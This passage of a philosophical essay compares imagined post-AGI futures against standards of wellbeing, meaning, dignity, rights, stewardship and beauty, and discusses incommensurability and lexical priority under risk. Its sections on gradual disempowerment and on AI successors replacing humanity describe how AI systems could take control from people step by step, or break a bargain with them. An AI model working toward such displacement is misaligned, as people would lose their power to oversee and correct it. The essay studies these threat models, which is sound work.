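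How we judge Untouched cosmos depends most on whether unseen beauty counts. If it does, the law protects an enormous amount of it, and the people there gain more than dignity as a quality by holding back. If beauty needs someone to appreciate it, they can still enjoy the night sky and their telescope pictures, but the countless canyons and ice fields that the law keeps anyone from ever seeing don't count. Careful settlers could appreciate those places without ruining them.

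Variety isn't a strong argument for the law either. Galaxies of rock and gas probably resemble one another far more than forests or civilisations do, so leaving the last billion alone adds little variety beyond the first few. The law would be much easier to defend if some planets in those galaxies had life, which settlers might destroy before anyone knew what it was.

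## Where the standards conflict

Untouched cosmos probably comes first on stewardship, yet on the linear total view its law wastes almost everything. The other futures also rise and fall with the standard:

| Standard | Common-sense utopia | Bliss machines | Managed humanity | Successor civilisation | Untouched cosmos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wellbeing (total view) | Good but small | Best if hedonism is true, otherwise disputed | Small | Best if hedonism is false | Small |
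| Meaning | Good | Worst | Poor | Anything from best to poor | Good |
| Dignity | Good | Worst as a quality, disputed as a status | Good only if people can take back control | Good as a status, unknown as a quality | Good, perhaps best |
| Rights | Good, if people reached it fairly | Worst, if anyone objected | Claims safe, few powers | Good | Good, but the law limits freedom |
| Stewardship | Close to best | Worst | Good only if people can dismiss the managers | Poor if humanity is a species, better if it is a civilisation | Probably best |
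| Beauty and variety | Good | Worst | Good, perhaps uniform | Widest range, unless the beings copy themselves | Depends on whether unseen beauty counts |

Bliss machines rank at or near the bottom in five of the six rows and may rank at the top in the sixth. Common-sense utopia never ranks last but rarely ranks first.

Several entries are conditional only because the descriptions leave out facts. If we learned that people in Managed humanity could dismiss their AI managers tomorrow, that future would do better on dignity, rights and stewardship without anyone changing their values. Other disagreements would remain however much we knew, because the standards work differently.

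### Four differences between the standards

One difference between the standards is whether value grows with size. Suppose Successor civilisation gained a second, equally large set of galaxies whose inhabitants lived much the same lives. On the total view, the future would be twice as good. But the addition would bring hardly any variety, and it wouldn't make anyone's status or rights more secure. The extra meaningful lives would count for something, though nobody knows how much. This difference matters a great deal when some futures fill 10²² star systems and others fill one. It would hardly matter in planning a village, because no plan could make the village a billion times bigger.

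The standards also differ on whether something equally good may replace what already exists. Suppose everyone on Earth painlessly vanished tonight and slightly happier strangers moved into their homes. Total wellbeing would rise, but judged by dignity, rights or stewardship, this would be a catastrophe. It would also end the marriages and unfinished projects that gave people's lives meaning.

The standards also disagree about whether it matters how a future came about. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* distinguishes visions that specify an end state from visions that specify a process, such as letting groups live as they choose while protecting everyone's right to leave. Anyone who judges a future by whether rights were respected has to look at the process, because the same utopia could follow a free vote or a coup. Stewardship also depends on how people behaved. On the total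 view, past suffering counts toward the total, but who caused it and why makes no further difference.

Finally, the standards apply to different things. Wellbeing, dignity and rights apply to individuals, stewardship mostly to humankind and its inheritance, and beauty to the world. Meaning can apply to one life or to history. In Successor civilisation, every individual may do well while humankind comes to an end and the world becomes richer. These judgments can all be true, just as a hospital can be good for its patients and bad for its neighbours. They conflict only when someone has to choose, and it is a further question whether there is always a right way to combine them.

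### Replacement by better successors

Successor civilisation does well on wellbeing because its description stipulates that its AI beings have richer lives than ours. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that computer systems capable of experience are possible in principle, and a 65 per cent chance that they will exist by 2100. Many expected that within a decade of the first one, such minds could have as much capacity for welfare as billions of humans, but the experts disagreed about whether this welfare would be positive or negative overall. The sample may also over-represent people who consider digital minds especially likely or important.

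That disagreement could reverse the total view's ranking. If suffering counts w times as much as equally intense happiness, a civilisation's total is positive only while suffering makes up less than 1/(1 + w) of its experience. With the weights of four to ten that MacAskill tentatively suggested, the limit is between 20 and 9 per cent. A successor civilisation in which a tenth of all experience was suffering could therefore be enormously good or worse than no civilisation at all, depending on the weight.

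Suppose the successors do live well. If the resources that keep one human at a wellbeing of 100 could support successors with a total of 10,000, total wellbeing is 9,900 lower for every human who remains. On the total view, it would be better for the successors to have everything. It is less clear which outcome is better by the standard of meaning, because the successors might continue human science and art, or might have no interest in them. Someone who thinks of humanity as part of what we hold in trust will want to keep it even if total wellbeing is lower as a result.

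One way to reduce the conflict is to divide the universe between humans and their AI successors. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes a "cosmic bargain" in which humanity accepts a limited share in exchange for survival and the chance to flourish within it. If humans kept the solar system and the successors took the other 10²² star systems, the loss on the total view would be roughly one part in 10²², and humanity and the Earth would survive. The AI systems would need a reason to offer such a deal, and something would have to stop them from breaking it later.

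The bargain wouldn't help in Successor civilisation, though, because the humans there are dying out because they don't want children, not because anyone is pushing them out. If persuasion failed, the only way to keep humanity going might be to force people to have children, which would violate their rights. So someone who cares about humanity's survival may try to change the last generations' minds, and may regret the outcome, but may not force them to have children. The standards still differ on how good this future is, but they differ much less on what anyone may do to prevent it.

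### Comfort without self-rule

Managed humanity could result from a coup, but *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without one, through a process it calls gradual disempowerment. AI systems improve in small steps and replace more and more human work and thinking, which weakens people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. According to the summary in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), which criticises this account, people lose first their jobs and then their part in economic decisions. AI-generated material changes how culture develops, and may exploit people's psychological weaknesses. The state becomes efficient but no longer has working democratic participation. By the end, the change is effectively irreversible.

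Each step in handing decisions to AI can be reasonable. A hospital lets an AI system assign beds because fewer patients die. A company replaces its managers with AI because its competitors already have. Voters let a system write the budget because the last human budget was worse. Nobody has to lie, threaten anyone or break a promise. If people gave up 5 per cent of their remaining influence each year, no single year would look like a turning point, but they would have only 8 per cent left after 50 years and 0.6 per cent after 100.

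This is hard to criticise in terms of constraints, which forbid particular acts, because no single act did much damage. People born later, who never agreed to any of it, have the best complaint, but it is hard to say which of their ancestors wronged them. Someone who judges only by pleasure has no complaint if the managers are competent. Meaning, dignity and stewardship give the clearest objections because they concern the condition people end up in, whether or not anyone is to blame for it.

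*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online reply, objects that handing decisions to AI isn't necessarily bad. It argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, could make much better decisions and even increase our effective control over what happens. On this view, refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake.

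This seems right about one kind of control. An airline passenger who can't fly a plane is much more likely to reach Lisbon if she leaves the flying to a pilot. But she chose Lisbon, and she can choose another airline next time. In Managed humanity, AI systems take every consequential decision, presumably including which goals to pursue. The reply defends delegation well in general, but is much less convincing when people can't reverse it.

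Jedlička doubts that people would lose control so quietly. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe each development reinforcing the next, with society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real societies contain conflict and organised resistance. People also act on what they expect. For example, depositors who fear that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing control to AI could similarly cause political upheaval long before AI was capable of taking control. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

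Jedlička is probably right that people would resist, but it is less clear that they would succeed. Strikes and protests work partly because employers and governments need people's cooperation, and they would need it less after each step of the handover. Resistance would also change how we judge the result. If the authorities had to suppress strikes and ban parties to complete the handover, they would have violated people's rights in ordinary ways, and Managed humanity would no longer be a case in which people are comfortable and no particular act wrongs anyone.

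*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* largely agrees with Kulveit and colleagues and finds no good solution. It says all the known options look horrible, especially to anyone who rejects on principle every collective method of steering the future. Rights conflict with each other here. To prevent the drift, a society might have to forbid the hospital from using the system, although the hospital wants to and patients will die without it. That would limit what people may do with their own affairs in order to protect a power they all share. One possible compromise is to allow any delegation that people could still reverse in practice, but few companies could reverse theirs after thirty years without human managers.

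### Settling the galaxies or leaving them alone

People who agree that humanity should settle space may still disagree about who should get it. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider two simple rules. If whoever arrives first may keep what they find, the tiny number of people most willing and able to grab resources could end up with most of them. If everyone alive gets an equal share and can't easily trade it, much of the universe may go to people who have no use for it, waste it or use it to do harm. The equal division is fairer, but it could produce much less wellbeing. Moorhouse and MacAskill think any allocation is likely to be catastrophic according to some moral view.

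The conflict between settling space and preserving it looks easier to resolve by compromise, at least with people who only want there to be plenty of wilderness. Setting aside 1 per cent of the 20 billion galaxies within reach would leave 200 million untouched, and a defender of the linear total view would lose only about 1 per cent of what she hoped for. But someone who values every untouched galaxy equally would lose 99 per cent of what she cares about. If both sides' values are linear in galaxies, neither can gain without the other losing. The reserve also does nothing for people who oppose settlement because they fear it will spread suffering.

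Another possibility is to wait. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes "waypoint futures", in which people put off permanent choices until they understand more about what is valuable. A delay still allows settlement later, whereas a settled galaxy can't be made untouched again. A thousand-year pause would take up only a millionth of a billion-year future. The essay lists three assumptions: what people learn has to be worth more than what is lost by waiting, the institutions that keep options open mustn't lock in a choice of their own, and AI that can help with moral philosophy and forecasting has to be safe to use in the meantime. The law in Untouched cosmos would itself lock in a choice if nobody could ever repeal it. A pause with an end date seems more defensible, although keeping everyone at home for a thousand years would be hard.

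### How people judge extinction

Parfit proposed a thought experiment that separates concern for existing people from concern for the long-run future. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. He believed the opposite, because only the second war ends human history.

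Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this on the British public (1,251 people), the American public (855) and Oxford students (196). They replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes and lowered the smaller death toll to 80 per cent to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and total extinction last then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or the one between 80 and 100 per cent dying. Schubert and colleagues counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

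Different groups read different versions. One was about zebras, and another involved sterility instead of death. A third reminded people to consider the long-term consequences. A fourth promised that if humanity survived, it would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. The percentages who found extinction uniquely bad were:

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
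| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 23 | 19 | 37 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | not tested |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 50 | 39 | not tested |
| Promised utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 |

All the differences from the basic version were statistically significant except the American result for sterility. Schubert and colleagues also tested 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Even with the basic version, 86 per cent of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad, and 95 per cent did so when told that survival would lead to a utopia.

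The results suggest that people respond to immediate deaths, but care about the long-run future when they think about it and expect it to be good. They don't show that people accept the total view. When a separate sample of 183 Americans was asked whether a happy person coming into existence makes the world better, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint. The utopia version also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, which the simple reminder did not. Some of the extra concern may have been about losing that knowledge and culture, not about missing out on happiness.

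Surveys by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, give some support to that interpretation. Between 66 and 70 per cent of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample said human extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither. The reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations and the pain of those who died, which suggests that people use several standards at once.

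Schubert and colleagues did not describe an outcome with AI successors, and Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction in general, which most participants took to mean a catastrophe full of suffering. The sterility version comes closest to Successor civilisation, but its victims didn't choose to be sterile and left no heirs. These surveys therefore don't show whether people would welcome successors who had better lives and preserved human culture.

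### Whether one standard can absorb the rest

Perhaps the conflicts are only apparent. Objective-list theorists already count knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty as parts of wellbeing, and they could add meaning, autonomy and dignified conduct. Wellbeing would then be the single standard, and the others would be names for parts of it.

This would explain why the standards so often agree about ordinary lives. A close friendship tends to make someone happier and give her life meaning, so we rarely have to choose between the two. It would also explain why many people who care about wellbeing still dislike Bliss machines. But putting everything on one list doesn't resolve the conflict, because we still have to decide how much each item counts. If people in Managed humanity gain comfort worth 10 and lose their autonomy, we have to decide whether autonomy is worth more than 10.

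A longer list also doesn't change the total view's structure. People would still be replaceable, provided the newcomers had enough autonomy and meaning as well as pleasure. The total view would still give no weight to Cohen's bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist. It also wouldn't count a beautiful canyon that nobody ever sees, because the canyon doesn't make any life better.

A standard that lets enough later happiness make up for a massacre only partly accounts for wrongs in history. Some wrongs also involve no loss. In Woodward's example, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the refusal saves his life because the plane crashes.

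A good steward looks after everything valuable, but she has to use the other standards to know which things are valuable, so stewardship cannot replace them.

Keeping several standards brings the opposite danger of counting the same good twice. Suppose life in one future has pleasure worth 10 and friendship worth 4, while life in another has pleasure worth 6 and friendship worth 7. If both goods are parts of wellbeing, the first life is better, by 14 to 13. If we then add a separate score for meaning and base it on friendship again, the second life scores higher, by 20 to 18, although we have learned nothing new about either life. To avoid this, we can define wellbeing as pleasure and score friendship under meaning, or include friendship in wellbeing and leave it out of meaning. We can still count benefits to different people separately when they come from the same thing. Darwin's discovery,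 for example, can have added meaning to his own life and also been useful to everyone else.

Readers can make the same mistake with the table of verdicts. Bliss machines does badly in five rows, but this is weaker evidence against it than it seems. Its marks for meaning, dignity as a quality and the appreciation of beauty are all low largely because its minds have no knowledge, friendship or autonomy. A hedonist who thinks these things have no value of their own will reject all three marks for the same reason. Managed humanity similarly loses marks for dignity, rights and stewardship if its people can't take back control. That could be one serious fault that matters in three ways, or one fault counted three times.

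## Whether the standards can be compared at all

Even after counting every good only once, people can still reach opposite verdicts on a future by different standards. Many then say that wellbeing, dignity and beauty "can't be compared", which could mean any of three things:

1. No common unit measures all the standards.
2. For some pairs of futures, neither is better overall and they aren't equally good either.
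3. One standard always comes first, so no gain on another can make up for a loss on it.

Two things can be comparable even if they have no common unit. The Pythagoreans discovered that no length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. The two are "incommensurable" in the original sense of the word, but as Andersson and Herlitz note in *Value Incommensurability*, the diagonal is clearly longer. The same can be true of values. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, compares Mozart with Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor. Music and sculpture have no common unit, but Mozart is clearly the more creative. Similarly, we don't need a common unit for reefs and freedom to see that common-sense utopia is better than a world of miserable slaves with slightly finer coral reefs.

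The third claim conflicts with the second in many cases. If dignity always comes first, we can rank any two futures that differ in dignity. People who say that dignity and money are incomparable often mean that dignity matters more, which is itself a comparison.

### Neither better nor equal

Suppose someone who cares about all six standards compares Common-sense utopia with Successor civilisation. The first keeps humanity, while the second has richer lives and far more of them. After long thought, she finds neither better overall. It would be natural to call this a tie, but the small-improvement argument gives a reason not to:

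1. Neither future is better than the other.
2. A slightly improved utopia, in which everyone lives one more healthy day, is better than the original utopia.
3. The improved utopia still isn't better than the successor civilisation.
4. If the original two were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other.
5. So they aren't equally good.

When two parcels balance exactly on a pair of scales, adding a coin to one tips the scales. The extra day doesn't change the comparison between the futures, so they weren't exactly equal in value. A defender of the linear total view will reject the first step because the successors have vastly more wellbeing, so the argument is for people who think things other than wellbeing matter too.

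One objection is that one future is better and we can't tell which. Chang answers with a choice between coffee and tea. You can know everything relevant about which tastes better to you and find that neither does, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. This argument is convincing for drinks but less so for whole futures, which nobody has experienced and whose descriptions leave out a great deal.

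Chang also has a more abstract argument that doesn't depend on judging any particular pair correctly. Imagine a series of utopias, each with longer lives than the last, running from one clearly worse than the successor civilisation to one clearly better. Assume that a single extra day is never enough to turn a worse future into a better one. Then no utopia in the series can be exactly as good as the successor civilisation. If one were, a utopia with half a day more would be better and a utopia with half a day less would be worse, although the two differ by only one day. So some utopias in the series must be neither better than the successor civilisation, nor worse, nor equally good.

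The assumption about a single day is plausible, but it resembles the assumption that losing one hair never makes a man bald, and this affects how we explain the result.

### Incomparable, on a par, or vague?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thinks such options are incomparable. His test is whether some third option could be better than one of them without being better than the other. He also thinks refusing to compare is part of some relationships. On his view, someone who calculates how much money would make up for lost time with her husband doesn't fully have the relationship that marriage is supposed to be. That may explain why people resist putting a price on what they are loyal to, but it is less clear that an impartial judge of futures should also refuse to compare.

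Ruth Chang thinks the options are comparable, but by a fourth relation, which she calls "on a par". In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they aren't equally creative. A series of sculptors starts with Michelangelo and ends with Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi. Chang thinks such a small change in one respect can't make two very different artists incomparable if they were comparable before. Working back up the series one sculptor at a time, she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.

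Chang accepts that this reasoning fails when we can't balance one consideration against another. Suppose we can't compare different people's wellbeing, and call one outcome better only if somebody gains and nobody loses. Two people have wellbeing of 10 and 9 in one outcome, and 9 and 10 in another, so the outcomes are incomparable. Raising the first person from 9 to 10 in the second outcome makes it better than the first, so a small change has made incomparable outcomes comparable. Anyone who thinks we can't balance dignity against wellbeing at all can therefore resist her argument.

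In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, the philosopher John Broome argues that the comparison is merely vague. He thinks "better" is like "redder". Some purples are definitely redder than a certain reddish orange, some are definitely less red, and for those in between there is no definite answer. We can make a vague word precise in several acceptable ways, which philosophers call sharpenings. On some sharpenings of "better", the utopia is better than the successor civilisation, and on others it is worse.

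Chang grants that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness. She objects that we can settle a vague question by deciding how to use a word. If it is unclear whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can call him bald. But if a teacher can't say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful, arbitrarily declaring Timmy's the winner leaves the question open, even though hardly anything depends on the answer.

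This seems true of futures too. A parliament that adopted a definition of "better" would not have settled whether the end of humanity would be a loss. Broome could reply that "better" is tied to what we ought to do, which nobody can change by redefining a word. Chang would then ask why vagueness about what we ought to do works differently from vagueness about baldness. Broome's explanation is still attractive, because it needs no new relation and helps with choices that people make one after another.

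### A safe journey and a dangerous one

The usual rule for rational choice is to pick an option at least as good as every alternative. When no option meets that condition, Sen's weaker rule is to pick one that no alternative is better than. That rule would let us choose either the utopia or the successor civilisation. Chang thinks this isn't enough, because a justified choice requires the options to be comparable. On her view, reason can't justify choosing either if they are incomparable, but if they are on a par, people can commit themselves to one, and the commitment gives them a new reason to prefer it. On Broome's view, neither choice is definitely permissible, but one may be closer to permissible than the other.

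Sen's rule can lead to trouble when choices come in sequence. Broome adapts Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in occupied France who is torn between looking after his mother and joining the Free French in Britain. On Monday he could make a fairly safe journey, but he decides to stay. On Tuesday only a dangerous route is left, and he takes it. Each day he chooses an option that is not worse than the alternative he has that day, yet he ends up making the dangerous journey when he could have made the safe one.

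Humanity could do the same over centuries. One generation might choose to continue a human utopia rather than give way to successors who would preserve all human art and languages. Its descendants might then give way to successors who would preserve only half as much.

If the options are incomparable or on a par, it is hard to explain what anyone did wrong. A commitment to the utopia would have made the second choice a mistake, but people don't always make commitments, and here different people make the second choice. Broome's view explains the mistake better. On any sharpening of "better", if the careful successors are better than the utopia, the first choice was wrong. If they are not, the utopia is at least as good as the careful successors and therefore better than the careless ones, so the second choice was wrong. One of the choices was therefore definitely wrong, even if there is no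 fact about which.

That explains the fault but doesn't prevent it. Broome denies that the student's first choice obliges him to stay at home on the second day, since the student may reasonably regret that choice. Some philosophers recommend making a plan and sticking to it, but Andersson and Herlitz ask why revising one should be irrational. It is even harder to see why a generation should have to follow its ancestors' plan. Generations would do better to keep the best version of each option available while they decide.

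### When one standard always comes first

Kant's claim that dignity is beyond price suggests a strict priority, on which no amount of comfort or happiness could make up for violating a single person's dignity. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) uses a simpler example, the principle that no number of mild headaches could outweigh an innocent person's life. Such a priority is clear enough when we know the outcomes of our choices, but we never know them for the far future.

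Suppose that settling a distant galaxy would give 10²⁰ people wonderful lives, with a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody would be enslaved. Staying at home carries no such risk. If slavery is infinitely bad, a billionth of that badness is still infinite, so the risk outweighs all the wonderful lives. The same reasoning would rule out any option even slightly more likely than another to lead to a violation of dignity. If violations count wherever they occur, it would also favor a future with no people, because there would be nobody whose dignity could be violated.

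Treating an outcome as infinitely bad also obscures important differences in how likely it is. In Smith's example, a doctor can choose among three medicines that all cure a fatal disease but might kill the patient, with probabilities of 20 per cent, 1 per cent and one in a hundred million. The expected loss is infinite for each, so under the theory the doctor may prescribe any of them.

Smith adopts a solution from the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach: keep a separate score for each value. One version compares options first by the risk of death and uses other values only to break ties. The doctor must then choose the third medicine. But the one-in-a-billion risk still rules out settling the galaxy. Two large plans almost never carry exactly the same risk, so wellbeing would almost never affect the decision.

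In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) sets out three ways of dealing with such risks and argues that all of them fail. One is to tolerate no risk at all. He points out that anything you do might break a promise you have forgotten making, so if you must never risk breaking one, you may not do anything. Another is to apply the priority only when a violation is certain. Almost nothing is certain, so the priority would almost never apply.

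The third way is to set a threshold and let large benefits justify any risk below it. Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent, and two independent projects each carry a 0.8 per cent risk of enslaving someone. Either is permissible if its benefits are large enough, but together they carry a risk of 1 − 0.992², or about 1.6 per cent, so doing both is forbidden. Huemer finds it absurd that two acts could each be permissible whether or not one does the other, while doing both is wrong. The problem is worse over a long future, because a civilisation that makes a billion decisions, each with an independent one-in-a-billion risk of a violation, has about a 63 per cent chance of committing at least one.

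A threshold also makes the verdict depend on how we describe the risk. A 2 per cent chance of a coup this century is above the threshold, but we could divide it into a hundred possible coups, one for each year, each with a chance of about 0.02 per cent, which is below the threshold. Barrington (2022) discusses "partition sensitivity" and "threshold manipulation" among the difficulties of ignoring small probabilities in *Deontological decision theory*.

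Smith proposes ignoring risks that are abnormal, rather than those that are improbable. If each of two events would be abnormal, it seems that it would also be abnormal for at least one of them to happen, so risks we can ignore needn't add up to one we can't. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* replies to objections from Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson. The obvious worry about using this proposal to judge the far future is that abnormal things happen often in a billion years. An automated army turning on its citizens might be abnormal, but planners certainly shouldn't ignore that risk.

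Another repair is to give strict priority only to a rule against *intending* harm, since people may be surer of their intentions than of the results. Huemer replies that people can have unconscious intentions, and that even someone who means to harm only the guilty may be unsure who is guilty. The rule also does little to rank futures, because what happens to people matters as well as what anyone intended.

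### From fifty years to forty-seven seconds

Strict priority has a second problem, because grave violations shade gradually into trivial ones. The philosopher Larry Temkin has emphasised series of steps from one to the other, which he calls spectrum cases. Suppose one innocent person spends 50 years in prison. It would be worse if ten innocent people spent 25 years there, and worse again if a hundred spent twelve and a half. At each step, the time halves and the number of people rises tenfold. After 25 steps, each person is held for about 47 seconds, which is as trivial as a brief wait at a door. There are now 10²⁵ of them, or a thousand per star system in a civilisation that fills 10²² systems.

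If each step makes things worse, and "worse than" carries over from step to step, then the 47-second waits are worse than the 50 years in prison. Most people find that absurd. Someone who gives strict priority to preventing long imprisonment will say that no number of 47-second waits could be as bad. But they must then accept that at some step, perhaps from a year to six months, no number of people held for half as long could be as bad as one person held for the full time. That is very hard to believe about any step.

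Temkin concludes that "worse than" isn't transitive. Each outcome is worse than the one before it, yet the first is worse than the last. As a result, someone who has to choose one of the 26 outcomes can't find a least bad one, since each is worse than some other. She might also pay a little for each swap to a better outcome and end up where she started with less money.

Andersson rejects this conclusion in his own chapter of the collection, partly by appealing to indeterminacy. It may be unclear at which step greater numbers stop making up for shorter sentences, just as it is unclear which lost hair makes someone bald. This view is less radical than Temkin's conclusion, and it doesn't require us to name a step. But we still have to accept that for some steps it isn't definitely true that enough of the shorter sentences would be worse.

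We could also give priority only to preventing imprisonment for a year or more. A million people imprisoned for 364 days would then count for less than one person imprisoned for 366. A more flexible approach is to add up only harms that are reasonably close in seriousness to the greatest harm at stake. Ten sentences of 25 years would then outweigh one of 50, but waits of 47 seconds would never count against it. This gives sensible answers when we compare two outcomes at a time, but over the whole series it produces Temkin's circle again.

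These drawbacks seem too serious for a ranking of futures. More plausibly, grave violations of dignity have very great but not unlimited weight, and the idea that dignity can't be traded off belongs among the constraints on how we treat people. Those constraints also need a way to deal with risk, and nobody has found one without drawbacks.

### How much the far future can outweigh

Some people claim that the far future outweighs everything else. On the linear total view, even a tiny chance of filling the galaxies outweighs a guaranteed good on Earth, as in the gamble on a near-best future. That would seem to justify almost any sacrifice today, such as clearing every forest and old city to build spacecraft.

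This reasoning puts all the gains and losses on one scale. If the loss of the forests and cities is incomparable with gains in wellbeing, the size of the gain doesn't by itself show that we should make the sacrifice. But when two options are incomparable, on a par or vaguely related, a large enough improvement to one can usually settle which is better, even though a small one doesn't, just as Mozart is clearly more creative than a bad enough sculptor. Suppose it is unclear whether humanity's survival is worth ten utopias or a million. Successors with the wellbeing of a thousand utopias would then be neither definitely better nor definitely worse than a surviving humanity, but successors with the wellbeing of 10²² utopias would be definitely better, since that is far above a million. To avoid this conclusion, someone would have to say either that the range has no upper limit, which brings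 back the problems of strict priority, or that wellbeing adds less and less value as it grows.

Incomparability also doesn't favour the present. If neither the forests nor the spacecraft come out ahead, people may choose the spacecraft.

Some reasons for caring about the far future don't depend on ranking every good outcome. If common-sense utopia and Successor civilisation are both better than extinction, we have a reason to prevent extinction however those two compare. We may also be able to improve our chances without ranking them, as a version of the philosopher Caspar Hare's puzzle about risk illustrates. Suppose one plan leads to the utopia if a coin lands heads and to the successors if it lands tails. Another leads to slightly improved successors on heads and a slightly improved utopia on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, neither plan's result is better than the other's. But the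 second plan offers the same chance of each kind of future, and a slightly improved version of each. Philosophers disagree about whether we must choose the second plan, but it is hard to see why it should matter which side of the coin leads to which future.

Many choices between helping people now and improving the far future involve only one standard. Buying malaria nets improves people's wellbeing now, while reducing the risk of extinction may make far more wellbeing possible later. The difficulty of comparing wellbeing with dignity or beauty is therefore no reason to buy the nets first. Someone who favors the nets needs a different reason, such as a special obligation to people alive today or a refusal to base decisions on tiny probabilities.

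## Whether the standards can be scored and weighted

Someone who refuses to act on tiny probabilities still has to decide how large a chance of a better future is worth a risk of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill use choices like this to give every future a number.

### A number from gambles

On their scale, extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1. The best feasible future is one as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go. They score Common-sense utopia by comparing a guarantee of it with a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. The utopia's score is the value of p at which the two are equally good, so if the guarantee is as good as a gamble with even odds, the utopia scores 0.5.

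The same method works for futures worse than extinction. Suppose a gamble gives the best feasible future with probability p and a terrible future of value v otherwise, and the gamble is exactly as good as extinction. Then

p + (1 − p)v = 0, so v = −p/(1 − p).

If a 50 per cent chance of the best future is just enough to make up for the risk of the terrible one, the terrible future scores −1. If it takes a 90 per cent chance, the score is −9.

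The method needs four assumptions:

1. Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
2. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
3. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. If A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, provided that everything else in the two gambles is the same.

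Anyone who thinks some futures are incomparable rejects the first assumption, and strict priority conflicts with the third. The French economist Maurice Allais showed that many people's choices conflict with the fourth. For example, someone might prefer a guaranteed utopia to a 90 per cent chance of the best feasible future, yet prefer a 9 per cent chance of the best future to a 10 per cent chance of the utopia. The second choice is equivalent to a 10 per cent chance of facing the first, so the assumption requires the same answer both times. Allais thought these preferences were sensible because certainty has value, but defenders of the assumption think they are a mistake.

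A score can also mix up how good a future is with how much someone dislikes risk. Two people might both give the utopia 0.9, one because she thinks the best feasible future would be only slightly better, and the other because she hates risking extinction, even though she thinks the best future would be vastly better. Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid this ambiguity by using the ranking of gambles to define amounts of value. That is a good definition, but under it a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the utopia contains nine-tenths of everything worth having.

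The scale is mainly useful for comparing improvements. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* points out that moving from a future worth 0.5 to one worth 0.6 matters as much as moving from 0 to 0.1. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and the future is worth 0.1 on average if it does. The expected value is then 0.08, and making survival certain would raise it to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. The calculation compares solving each problem completely, which nobody can do, so it doesn't show where a year's work would achieve more.

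A low score can also make a future sound worse than it would be. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer session, Moorhouse warns that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one may sound barren, even though its joy and freedom would be real and could far exceed everything people have enjoyed so far.

### Adding up the standards

Most people have no idea whether they would swap Common-sense utopia for a 60 per cent chance of the best feasible future. It may be easier to score a future on each standard separately and then combine the scores. The scores below are invented, and run from 0 to 1 on each standard:

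| | Wellbeing | Meaning | Dignity | Stewardship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Successor civilisation | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Managed humanity | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Bliss machines | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Four methods give these totals:

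| | Equal weights | Double weight on wellbeing | Scores multiplied | Wellbeing scale stretched, equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.216 | 0.575 |
| Successor civilisation | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.060 | 0.66 |
| Managed humanity | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.017 | 0.30 |
| Bliss machines | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.00025 | 0.30 |

With equal weights, each standard counts for 25 per cent and the utopia narrowly wins. If wellbeing gets twice the weight of each other standard, 40 per cent against 20, the successors come first, because wellbeing is one of their best scores and the utopia's worst. Bliss machines also overtakes Managed humanity. The successors take the lead once wellbeing counts for more than about 31 per cent, if the other three standards share the remaining weight equally. Few people could say whether wellbeing deserves 25 per cent of the weight or 35, so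 these scores can't be used to decide which of the two futures is better.

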